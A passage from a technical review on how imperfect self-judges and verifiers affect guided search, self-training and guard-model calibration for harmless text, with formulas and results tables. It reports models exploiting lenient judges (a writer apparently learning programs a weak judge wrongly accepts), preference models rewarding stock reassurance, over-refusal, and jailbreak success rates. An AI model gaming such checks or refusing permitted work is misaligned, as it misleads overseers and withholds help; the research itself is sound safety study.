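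Success is also rarer in programming. Without a judge, CodeLlama solved 16% of Bird, a harder set of database questions, while LLaMA 30B answered 82% of the sensitive questions harmlessly. A program has to be correct in every detail, but many answers to a sensitive question are harmless, including a refusal. The 90% figure therefore applies to particular tasks and a particular search, compared with re-ranking by the same judge, and isn't a minimum for every use of a self-judge.

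Still, later work supports the view that a bad judge can hurt a search more than it hurts simpler methods. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that guided search beat repeated sampling at first but fell behind as both generated more candidates, because the judge discarded valid partial solutions. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), advises against tree search when the judge's scores correlate only weakly with correctness. It also reports that tree search usually brings marginal gains on open-ended writing, where no program can check the result. The survey's warning is partly based on experiments by Chen and colleagues, so it is not fully independent evidence.

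### Cutting off good openings

False alarms add up in a search that discards partial drafts, just as they do when a model repeatedly checks a single draft. If the false-alarm rate is *r* and errors are independent, a good path survives *k* checks with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. At a 10% rate, the probability of surviving ten checks is 35%.

In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this on logic puzzles with 50 true-or-false variables. They made a perfect detector of dead ends err at chosen rates.

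| Error rate | Puzzles solved when the detector wrongly discards good paths | Puzzles solved when it wrongly keeps dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 100% |
| 30% | 17.4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

With a 10% chance of error at each decision point, a path with 20 of them would survive only 12% of the time. The search still solved most of the puzzles because they usually had several routes to a solution. Keeping a dead end only wasted time, since it eventually led to a contradiction with the puzzle's rules.

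For harmful text, by contrast, the judge's misses generally matter more for safety than its false alarms. No exact rule identifies a harmful draft at the end, so one that the judge misses can reach the user. After a false alarm, the software can nearly always find another harmless answer or refuse, but the result may be unhelpful if only a few paths lead to a useful answer. RAIN reduces this risk while it explores, because it never discards a run permanently and its selection rule brings neglected runs back. However, it can't remove a run once it has added it to the answer.

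Small scoring errors can also accumulate when the search prunes nothing. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where every string without a *c* is equally acceptable. The judge always rejects *c*, but it scores partial strings slightly too high if they end in *a*. If the excess is 10%, each step picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The effect is hardly noticeable in ten letters, but it adds about 24 extra *a*'s in a thousand. All the strings are still acceptable, but the bias in which ones the search produces grows with their length.

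In their other example, the judge gives the correct score one step late. The score doesn't help with the current choice, so a search that only moves forward does no better than one with no judge. But the score does show whether the previous choice was good, so a search that can go back could use it. Rohatgi and colleagues designed such a search, called VGB, which erases text with a probability that depends on the judge's scores and the model's own probabilities. They proved that, for a broad class of the judge's errors, VGB's accuracy does not fall as the text gets longer. They tested it on tasks such as matching brackets and writing test cases for code, but not on tasks involving harm.

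False alarms need not accumulate if the judge predicts whether the completed answer will be safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained classifier to estimate the probability of this. At every token, the method excludes any choice that would take the estimated probability below a threshold *t*. RAIN instead judges whether the text so far is harmful.

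Suppose the estimates are exact and a model answers every prompt safely with probability *h*. The share of safe answers that the filter would ever disturb, however long they are, is then at most

*t*/(1 − *t*) × (1 − *h*)/*h*.

With *h* = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.2, this is 2.8%. Few safe answers pass through a point with a true 20% chance of ending safely, because text continued from there ends badly four times out of five. On a prompt with *h* = 0.1, the formula gives more than 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

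Real estimates contain errors, and the guarantee then fails. Einbinder and colleagues instead set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers, which requires trustworthy labels. Their hard cut-off is also less sensitive to small scoring errors than methods that raise or lower every token's probability according to its score, because a small error changes the filter's decision only if the true value is close to the threshold. This advantage disappears when many values lie near the threshold.

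### When no judge would be better

A bad judge can harm a search as well as waste effort. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, studied a search for the best way to build a prediction program from a table of data. On each dataset, the software could try eight of 96 ready-made designs. A language model read the results so far, commented on them and chose the next design. The baseline search chose all eight at random.

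With Llama 3.1 8B as the critic, the search did worse than random on seven of the eight datasets. The final program's AUROC was typically 0.03 lower, but on one dataset it fell from 0.93 to 0.68. The critic had found a strong design in the first round and praised it in every later round, yet it kept proposing worse ones. Even an ideal critic could not have gained as much as 0.01 on any dataset, so the risk was far larger than the possible benefit.

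Random mistakes were almost harmless. The software kept the best design found so far, so a random suggestion amounted to one more random try. Mistakes in a consistent direction used up the tries that might have found something better. Du and colleagues describe this with a simple model. In each round, the critic does as well as the best of *L* random tries with probability *q*, makes a useless suggestion with probability *b*, and otherwise chooses at random. It can help only if

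*q*(*L* − 1) > *b*.

When good options are common, the critic can meet the condition and still do worse than random choice. Suppose half of all options are good, *q* and *b* are both 0.3, and *L* is 3. The left side is 0.6, twice the right side, but the critic finds a good option in only 46% of rounds, compared with 50% for random choice. Searches for harmless text often resemble this case, because most drafts are already harmless, which leaves a competent judge little room to improve on them.

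The losses nearly vanished on the three datasets that the researchers retested with 250 designs and 20 tries. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within 0.006 of random search on all six datasets tried, though the much larger Llama 3.3 70B did worse than random search on five of them. The average loss disappeared when the search ignored the critic after any suggestion that failed to improve the result.

That remedy relies on a measured score for every design. RAIN has no such measurement, because its only evidence that one draft is better than another comes from the self-judge. A consistent error by the judge could therefore steer the search away from good drafts and make it keep a bad one. Anyone who deploys a self-judged search can at least run Du and colleagues' basic comparison, using outside labels to compare the search's results with and without the judge.

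### Newer searches for safety

No published safety experiment appears to have varied a self-judge's accuracy while keeping the search the same, as Chen and colleagues did for programs. Newer methods mostly replace the self-judge. *Saffron-1* (2025) trains special models to score partial answers, and *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) uses a trained critic to guide its search. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses outside models to score safety and helpfulness, and adjusts the relative weight of safety. Estimates of how accurate a self-judge must be to guide a search for harmless text are therefore still based on RAIN's few models and on other tasks.

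Expectations for methods of this general kind have also fallen. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Methods that intervene while a model writes, or rewrite its answer afterwards, made the models only modestly safer, though they usually did little damage to their other abilities.

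*STAIR* (2025) keeps the self-judge and guides its tree search with the model's own ratings of safety and helpfulness. It combines the ratings so that a safe answer always scores higher than an unsafe one. Among unsafe answers, a more helpful one scores lower, because usable instructions for a crime do more harm. If the model rates an unsafe answer as safe, however, the answer scores higher for being helpful. *STAIR* then trains the model on the reasoning that the search produces, so such a mistake can carry over into the trained model.

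## What happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts?

When a model approves a harmful draft and is then trained on that verdict, it becomes more likely to write similar text later, including in answers to other prompts. Because the same network writes and judges, an update meant to change its writing can also change its judging. Even if the judge's weights are kept fixed, each update changes the drafts it judges, so error rates measured on earlier drafts may no longer hold.

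The simplest form of self-training discards the drafts that the judge flags and trains the model to imitate the rest. Reinforcement learning instead turns each verdict into a reward and makes highly rewarded drafts more likely. A third method has the judge compare two drafts and trains the model to favour the winner.

### How much can the verdicts add?

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring, before a model is trained on its own verdicts, how much it could gain from them. This measure, the generation-verification gap, is the average quality of the model's drafts after they are filtered or reweighted using the verdicts, minus their average quality before. Despite its name, it isn't the difference between the model's scores on judging and writing tests. Training can then give the model this gain, minus whatever it loses by imitating the selected drafts imperfectly.

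For a yes-or-no filter, with the harmless share *h*, the Youden index *J* and the pass rate *s*, the gap is

*h*(1 − *h*)*J*/*s*.

In the running example, filtering raises the harmless share from 90% to 97.6%, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. If the model learned to imitate the passed drafts perfectly and the judge kept the same error rates, a second round would raise the share to 99.5% and a third to 99.9%. Training could therefore exceed the ceiling on selection, because each round applies the judge to a better set of drafts.

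Real models gained much less regularly than this. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each problem from models that had received only basic training, and had each model judge its own answers. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly all the judging methods. Larger models gained, but not on every task. Qwen 2 72B answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers changed that by less than one percentage point, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. The same model solved only 9% of small Sudoku puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. Qwen 2 versions with up to 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing on Sudoku, even though checking a finished puzzle is far easier than solving one.

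The gains also ran out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics with four sizes of Qwen 1.5, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The models became more likely to answer correctly at the first attempt, but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. The judge may have caused this decline by rejecting rare correct answers, so that the model settled on a wrong answer to some questions. Part of the first-round improvement in the two smaller models was only better formatting, which made correct answers easier for the scoring program to find.

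### The sign of the Youden index

*Rate or Fate?* presents a theory in which the direction of reinforcement learning depends on whether the judge's index is above or below zero. The theory covers GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method in which the model writes several drafts for one prompt and the judge gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The software subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Drafts with a positive result become more likely, and the others less likely.

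A harmless draft earns an average reward of 1 − *r*, and a harmful one earns *m*. The difference is *J*, and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into *J*/√(*s*(1 − *s*)), or about 1.9 in the running example. This is how much more credit a harmless draft receives than a harmful one. If *b* = 1 − *h* is the harmful share for one prompt and *η* is the learning rate, the harmful share changes at the rate

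d*b*/d*t* = −*η* × *J* × *b*²(1 − *b*)² / √(*s*(1 − *s*)).

The factors multiplying −*J* on the right are all positive, so the harmful share falls towards zero if *J* is above zero, rises towards 100% if *J* is below zero, and has no tendency to move in either direction if *J* is exactly zero. The paper's title refers to the first case, in which a poor judge slows training but leads to the same end point as a perfect one. Because of the terms in *b*, learning is slowest on prompts where nearly all the drafts are alike. A model that never writes a harmless draft for some prompt can't learn to do so from verdicts on that prompt.

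The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen 2.5 3B on 10,239 Python problems, where correct programs took the place of harmless drafts. They flipped the programs' test results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| Youden index, *J* | Wrong programs passed, *m* | Correct programs rejected, *r* | Solved after training |
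|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results change sharply at zero, where a judge is no better than guessing. Training with a judge only slightly worse than that destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while training with a judge that had the error rates of the running example gave almost three quarters of the improvement from perfect rewards. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether models trained with weaker judges would eventually have reached the same accuracy as with perfect rewards.

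The two rows with an index of 0.3 differ because the standard deviation in the equation differs. If all the problems are equally hard, then by the equation this model should at first learn about 2.3 times as fast from a judge that errs only by rejecting correct programs as from one that errs only by passing wrong ones. For a model whose drafts are 90% harmless, the order reverses, and false alarms slow training about 2.6 times as much as misses do. These ratios describe only speed. A miss also rewards harmful text directly, which matters more when the judge keeps missing the same text.

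Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so the judge's quality affects the final result as well as the speed of training. As long as *J* is positive, the harmful share ends between zero and its original level. When the penalty is strong, the reduction is roughly proportional to *J*.

### What an average index hides

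The equation applies to each prompt separately, but developers usually measure a judge on many prompts at once. Suppose a judge has an index of 0.7 on 80% of prompts and −0.3 on the other 20%. Its average index is 0.5, which looks safe. If the prompts don't affect one another and 10% of the drafts are harmful at the start, training drives the harmful share to zero on the 80% of prompts with a positive index and to 100% on the rest. The overall harmful share doubles to 20%.

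The overall share of harmful drafts would probably give little early warning that the model is getting worse on a minority of prompts. If the judge misses 80% of harmful drafts on those prompts and wrongly flags half of the harmless ones, the overall share still falls at first, because the model improves on the other prompts faster than it worsens on these. A negative index on a minority of prompts is plausible, since the HarmBench classifier scored −0.10 on a set of difficult answers by Llama 3.1 8B.

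A good index can also fall to zero during training even if the judge doesn't change. The equation assumes that the judge's errors are random on each draft. If the judge instead always passes the same 20% of harmful drafts, catches the rest, and always rejects the same harmless ones, training on the passed drafts still raises the harmless share from 90% to 97.6%. But every remaining harmful draft is now a kind the judge passes, so its index on new drafts is zero and further rounds add nothing. The model stays at the ceiling on selection. If the judge's misses are fixed but its false alarms are random, the index drops to −0.1 and the model slowly gets worse.

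### Random and persistent errors in code

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors in more detail. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests, and scored it by the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. Training with perfect rewards raised the score from 0.487 to about 0.89. In the main experiment, they reversed all the test results for each group of programs with a chosen probability. The final score stayed within one point of clean training with up to 20% of groups reversed, and within about two points at 30%, which corresponds to an index of 0.4. It dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are rough, and at 20% the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

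The pattern of errors mattered even when the error rate was the same. At 10% noise, reversing the results for whole groups of programs hardly affected the final score (0.883, compared with 0.884 for clean training). Reversing all the results for individual programs lowered it to 0.863, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.852. Reversing a whole group inverts the order of its programs but keeps that order consistent, so the many correct groups outweigh the reversed ones. Errors on individual programs scramble the order within a group. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the ranking of the three kinds of error is only suggestive.

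Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so these experiments leave out the fixed blind spots of real judges. In two further runs, they replaced the tests with language models. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the writer finished with a score of 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the judge's ratings kept rising. That judge recognised more than 90% of the correct results but also accepted more wrong ones. The writer may have learned to produce programs that the judge wrongly accepted, though a single run can't establish this.

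Persistent errors don't always do so much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied programming problems whose original tests always accept certain wrong programs. One group of models was trained with those tests, about three per problem, and another with roughly a hundred extra tests per problem. The main comparison used five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model per group, and the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.2 points higher on new problems. Zhang fixed the analysis in advance, and the results rule out an average loss of more than about 0.75 points from using the original tests at this scale.

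The average loss was small, but the rewards were much less reliable on some problems than on others. On problems that a check before training had marked as leaky, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that about 48% were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of these cases.

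The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow, even in follow-up runs that trained two other small models for twice as long. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before this training, so it seems to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching the models to seek out weak tests. This fits the theory in *Rate or Fate?*, since tests that are too lenient but usually right have an index well above zero. Larger models or longer training might behave differently. Zhang also cites controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which systematic wrong approvals caused anything from a plateau to a collapse, depending more on their pattern than their rate.

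A separate exploratory test fits Iyengar's finding that wrong programs by better models are harder to catch. Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the leaky tests. Its AUROC was 0.89 on programs by the small Qwen model and 0.62 on its own programs. MiMo-v2.5-Pro's AUROC fell similarly, from 0.79 to 0.64. Scores stayed low when the two judges exchanged programs, so the drop probably occurred mainly because the stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot, not because the judges favoured their own programs.

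### When errors point the same way

The example with the 20% minority assumed that prompts don't affect one another, but in a real model they share weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that this sharing can limit the harm from many of a model's wrong labels. They studied mathematics problems for which the model writes 16 answers and treats the most common one as correct. A typical update combines training signals from hundreds of problems, and a problem's own signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

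A wrong label therefore does little damage unless other wrong labels push the weights in the same direction. A hundred errors of equal size add up to about ten times a single error if their directions are unrelated, and to a hundred times if they share a direction. The correct labels share a direction, so in a large enough batch they outweigh unrelated errors, however common those are. A larger batch doesn't help them outweigh a shared error, because that error grows as fast as they do.

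Wilson and colleagues checked this on Qwen3 1.7B by comparing the direction of the expected update under various labels with its direction under the true labels. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the update points away from the correct one. Values slightly above 1 are due to measurement error.

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Similarity to the correct update |
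|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 8% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 31% | 1.04 |
| Flips according to length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flips according to length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips according to length | 31% | −0.13 |

In the lower rows, the researchers mislabelled the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. When 31% of the labels were wrong, random errors preserved the direction of training, while a consistent length bias destroyed it. Neither accuracy nor the index alone could have distinguished the two cases.

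This weakens the earlier warning about minorities. If the judge's mistakes on the bad 20% of prompts are unrelated to each other, training on the other 80% may improve the model there too. In a first batch of Qwen3 4B's training, the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of the problems whose most common answer was wrong. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the rest of the batch protects the model much less.

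Similar updates still produced models that differed in accuracy. On one test, voting over 64 answers gave the right result for 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training on the most common answers and 84.5% after training on the correct ones. Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain the difference. The errors in successive updates were only slightly related, but the small part they shared may build up over a long run.

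### From checking programs to judging harm

These results apply to harm only if the judge's index is above zero for each kind of harm, on the drafts the model currently writes. Small self-judges can have an index above zero on average. In tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had indexes of 0.40 and 0.31 on their own finished answers. Those figures describe the models before training and are little evidence about particular kinds of harm.

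The judge's errors must also be mostly unrelated from one prompt to the next, but the evidence on this condition is less favourable. Gemini, for example, often failed to detect that financial advice lacked a warning. That error would reward the same omission on every such prompt, much like the length bias. Judges' verdicts also depend on tone and wording, which can vary in the same way across thousands of prompts.

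A model can always be harmless by refusing to answer, but it can't produce a correct program that way. Even a perfect judge of harm, used as the only reward, could therefore teach the model to refuse everything. Safety training also needs a measure of whether the answer is useful, and that measure can be wrong too.

### Preference labels in Constitutional AI

In the second stage of Constitutional AI, a model already trained on revised drafts wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts, nearly all designed to provoke harm. A separate feedback model chose the less harmful answer according to one of sixteen written principles, picked at random. The probabilities it gave to the two answers became the label. Anthropic's researchers combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on both, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

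Training the preference model on the feedback model's probabilities worked much better than recording only which answer won. When the feedback model was unsure, its probabilities were close to 50%, so the choice had little influence on the preference model. This advantage was lost when the feedback model reasoned step by step, because it then gave almost every choice a probability near 0% or 100%. Training on these labels made the final model's answers more extreme.

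As a remedy, the researchers clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% helped more. In a standard preference model, a label of 99% corresponds to a difference of 4.6 between the two answers' scores, and a label of 60% to a difference of only 0.4. Clamping thus greatly reduces the influence of a confident mistake, but it also weakens correct labels, and a wrong label still favors the worse answer. If the feedback model makes the same mistake throughout the data, the preference model will still learn it.

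Crowdworkers judged models trained this way more harmless than models trained on human labels for both qualities, with little loss of helpfulness. With too much training, though, the models responded harshly to people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. The preference model had apparently learned to reward such phrases regardless of context, a clear case of a shared error. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and using many principles made the preference model more robust.

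### A reward from the model itself

SDGO comes closer to pure self-judgement because the model being trained also supplies the whole reward. Models answer many harmful requests that they recognise as harmful, and SDGO exploits this. Ding and colleagues had the model judge whether the request was harmful, whether its own response was harmful and whether that response was appropriate.

| Request judged | Response judged | Reward if appropriate | Reward if inappropriate |
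|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The verdict on appropriateness is meant to prevent blanket refusal. If the model refuses a request that it considers harmless, it should judge the refusal inappropriate and lose half a point. Training ran for three rounds of 2,000 prompts, a mixture of harmful and harmless requests with and without jailbreaks. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO updated the model. The updated model then wrote and judged the responses in the next round.

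After training, the share of successful attacks on 480 harmful prompts outside the training set fell from 34% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 81% to 0% for Qwen 2.5 7B, with GPT-4o as the outside judge. These prompts used the same four kinds of jailbreak as the training set. On 300 other prompts, which either combined familiar jailbreaks with new requests or used two unfamiliar jailbreaks, the rate fell from 28% to 0% for Llama and from 51% to 3% for Qwen.

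Training apparently lowered attack success more than a filter could have. Blocking responses to the requests that each model recognised as harmful would have left attack success at 13% for Llama and 19% for Qwen. One explanation is that what each model learned from recognised requests carried over to unrecognised ones through the shared weights, as in the mathematics experiments. The judge may also have recognised more harmful requests during training than in the recognition test, because it was given the response as well as the request, and more detailed instructions.

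Refusals of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest rose only a little, from 6% to 10% for Llama and from 2% to 6% for Qwen. When the same models were trained on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, more attacks succeeded (4% for Llama and 6% for Qwen) and the models refused more of the harmless questions (12% and 17%). The refusal figures are crude, because the researchers identified refusals by phrases such as "It's important to", which can also occur in a helpful answer. Scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions changed by no more than three points.

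Under the reward table, a blind spot could also make the model worse. Suppose the model misclassifies a harmful request as harmless and fails to flag the harm in its own compliant answer. That answer earns 0.5, while a refusal counts as unhelpful and loses 0.5, so training makes compliance more likely. The outside judge, GPT-4o, found no sign of this on the tested jailbreaks, but a kind of harm that neither model detects would not have shown up.

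### Degenerate outputs in a small model

A judge that looks for harm may also miss other faults in a text, and a model trained on that text can learn them. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated a version of Constitutional AI with Llama 3 8B. The model criticised and revised its answers to toxic questions, and was then trained on about 10,000 of the revised conversations. In the second stage, GPT-4o provided another 5,000 training examples by choosing the less harmful of two answers, so only the first stage relied on Llama's own judgement.

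The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. Average helpfulness also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of that loss came in the second turn of a conversation, where the score dropped by one point.

In some conversations, the trained model also repeated polite closing sentences such as "Have a great day! :)" over and over. Zhang traced this to the first stage, in which many of the model's revisions ended in repeated emojis. The critique prompts were about harm, and repeated emojis are not harmful, so the emojis stayed in. The model then appears to have learned to repeat emojis and extended the repetition to whole sentences.

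Zhang suggests that self-improvement appears only in larger models, but one 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence. SDGO worked on a model of the same size without any reported collapse, perhaps because its reward also penalised inappropriate responses. Zhang recommends cleaning the revisions before training on them, but did not test whether that would solve the problem.

### Two judges inside one model

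Self-rewarding language models repeatedly write answers, judge them and train on those judgments, in the hope that each round improves the judging as well as the writing. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found reason to doubt that the judging improves as much as the writing. They trained Mistral 7B for three rounds on general instructions, not on harm, and measured its preferences in two ways. They asked it to score its own answers, and they calculated how much more likely training had made each answer, compared with a reference model, which shows what the model has in effect learned to prefer.

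The two methods preferred different answers in about half of the pairs in every round, about as often as two coin flips would differ. If their errors are independent, a disagreement rate of exactly 50% means that at least one method does no better than chance. On pairs from the previous round's training, the learned preferences mostly reproduce the earlier model's labels, so the 48% to 50% disagreement there suggests that the updated judge would reverse nearly half of those labels. It may be correcting old mistakes or making new ones.

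Zhou and colleagues penalised disagreement during training and used a pair only when both methods preferred the same answer. They also varied the judging prompt, swapped the order of the answers and corrected for a preference for long answers, which addresses some errors that the two methods might share. The resulting model did better on tests of general helpfulness and was a better judge than a model trained by ordinary self-rewarding. Applied to judgments of harm, the same rule would remove pairs on which the two methods disagree, but it would keep any pair in which both fail to detect the same danger.

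## What does miscalibration change, and how can a self-judge be tested?

A judge can rank drafts well and still state the wrong probabilities. This matters when scores are used to decide what to release on the assumption that, for example, one in a hundred drafts scored at 1% is harmful. A developer who instead picks a threshold by testing it on labelled drafts doesn't need the scores to be probabilities.

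### Turning costs into a threshold

The earlier rule for when to release a passed draft compared the odds that it was harmless with the relative cost of harm. The same comparison gives a threshold on the probability of harm, *p*. If releasing a harmful draft costs 50 times as much as withholding a harmless one, releasing costs less on average when

50*p* < 1 − *p*,

which means that *p* must be below 1/51, or about 2%. If a harmful release costs *c* times as much as a needless refusal, the threshold is 1/(1 + *c*).

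If the judge estimates a 1% chance of harm when the true chance is 10%, the software releases drafts that it should withhold. In every 1,000 such drafts, the 100 harmful ones cause a loss of 5,000 units, whereas withholding all 1,000 would have caused a loss of 900. The opposite error does less damage. If the judge estimates 10% when the true chance is 1%, withholding 1,000 drafts causes a loss of 990 units, whereas releasing them would have caused a loss of 500.

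The software can also send a draft to a human reviewer. If a review costs half as much as a needless refusal and always gives the right answer, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to release drafts below 1%, refuse those above 50% and send the rest to the reviewer. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind for an agent that either acts on its own prediction or defers to a person. It also proves that a constant bias in the agent's probabilities raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) adds a second model that estimates whether a moderator's verdict is right, and sends the doubtful ones to a person. A review cost about 64% as much as a mistake in that study, but only 1% as much as a miss in the example above, which justifies far more reviews.

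Exaggerated probabilities needn't change which draft is chosen for a single prompt, because that choice requires only a ranking, but they can change the result of a search that averages scores. Suppose one opening has two continuations that each have a 0.60 chance of being harmless, while another has continuations with chances of 0.95 and 0.35. The second opening is better on average, by 0.65 to 0.60. An overconfident judge that scores 0.35 as 0.10, 0.60 as 0.90 and 0.95 as 0.99 still ranks the continuations correctly. But its averages are 0.90 for the first opening and about 0.55 for the second, so the search picks the worse opening.

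### Expected calibration error

The formula for the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

The sum runs over the confidence bins, *n* is the number of verdicts in a bin, and *N* is the total. The judge in the running example gets 890 of 1,000 verdicts right, and its confidence might look like this:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
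|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 658 | 94% | 5 points |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 0 points |
| 60% | 100 | 72 | 72% | 12 points |

The ECE is 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 12, or 4.7 percentage points. That is low by the standards of published judges, but the miscalibration can still lead to a large loss. Suppose 600 of the 700 most confident verdicts are "harmless", and all 20 of the judge's misses are among those 600. Then 3.3% of the 600 drafts are harmful, although the judge's estimate is 1%. With a threshold of 2%, the software releases them all, for a loss of 1,000, whereas withholding them would have led to a loss of 580.

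Calibration also depends on how common harmful text is. Many tests use equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Suppose a judge is calibrated on such a test and gives a draft a 10% chance of being harmful, or odds of 1 to 9. If only 10% of the deployed model's drafts are harmful, and the distribution of scores within each group stays the same, the correct odds are 1 to 81, a chance of about 1.2%. The 2% threshold then corresponds to an original score of about 15%.

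### Guard models in 2024 and 2026

The best calibration data on judgments of harm come from dedicated guard models. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine of them and found that even the lowest average expected calibration errors were 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge. The models were usually overconfident. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts.

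The researchers tried to correct the scores without retraining the models. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a number *T*, chosen using labelled examples. With *T* = 2, a probability of 99% becomes 91%, while 50% is unchanged. Contextual calibration, which needs no labels, gives the guard a blank text, treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as a bias, and divides that bias out of later scores. The table shows the average ECE on responses for six of the models.

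| Guard model | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% |
| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| WildGuard | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| MD-Judge | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine models on responses, by at most 3.3 points. The researchers had chosen each temperature on a different dataset, which probably limited the gain. Contextual calibration made seven of the nine worse on responses, though it helped five of the six models that also judged prompts.

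WildGuard was the exception on prompts. It gave a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, and the correction treated that confidence as bias, although a blank prompt really is harmless. The correction therefore multiplied the odds of harm by 199 for all other prompts. WildGuard's ECE then fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful prompts and rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on a mixed set from OpenAI, as one would expect if it now classified nearly everything as harmful.

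Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. Llama Guard 2's ECE was 5.8% on responses by Qwen and 39.4% on those by Zephyr, so a developer can't assume that a published figure applies to another model's responses.

Newer guards are still overconfident. Lek, Mălan and colleagues compared 13 guard models on seven datasets in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) and found average ECEs between 8.8% and 25.8%. Their own LLaDA-Guard had the lowest. It estimates how probable a text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, and compares the two. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked harmful text slightly better, but it had an ECE of 13.8% and made more mistakes with over 90% confidence.

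ECE alone can miss such confident mistakes. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, at 12.7% and 12.6%, but their negative log-likelihoods were 1.69 and 0.50. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the guard gave to the correct label. A harmful text adds 4.6 to the total if the guard calls it 1% likely to be harmful, and 9.2 if the guard calls it 0.01% likely. Llama Guard 4's higher average suggests that it was far more certain when it was wrong.

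### Why rescaling cannot rescue a weak judge

Temperature scaling applies one increasing function to every score, so it keeps the drafts in the same order and can't change AUROC. It also can't change the available combinations of miss and false-alarm rates, because any threshold on the new scores flags exactly the drafts that some threshold on the old scores would have flagged. Contextual calibration has the same limit when there are only two labels. It can change verdicts at a fixed threshold of 50%, but a developer could get the same verdicts by moving the threshold on the original scores.

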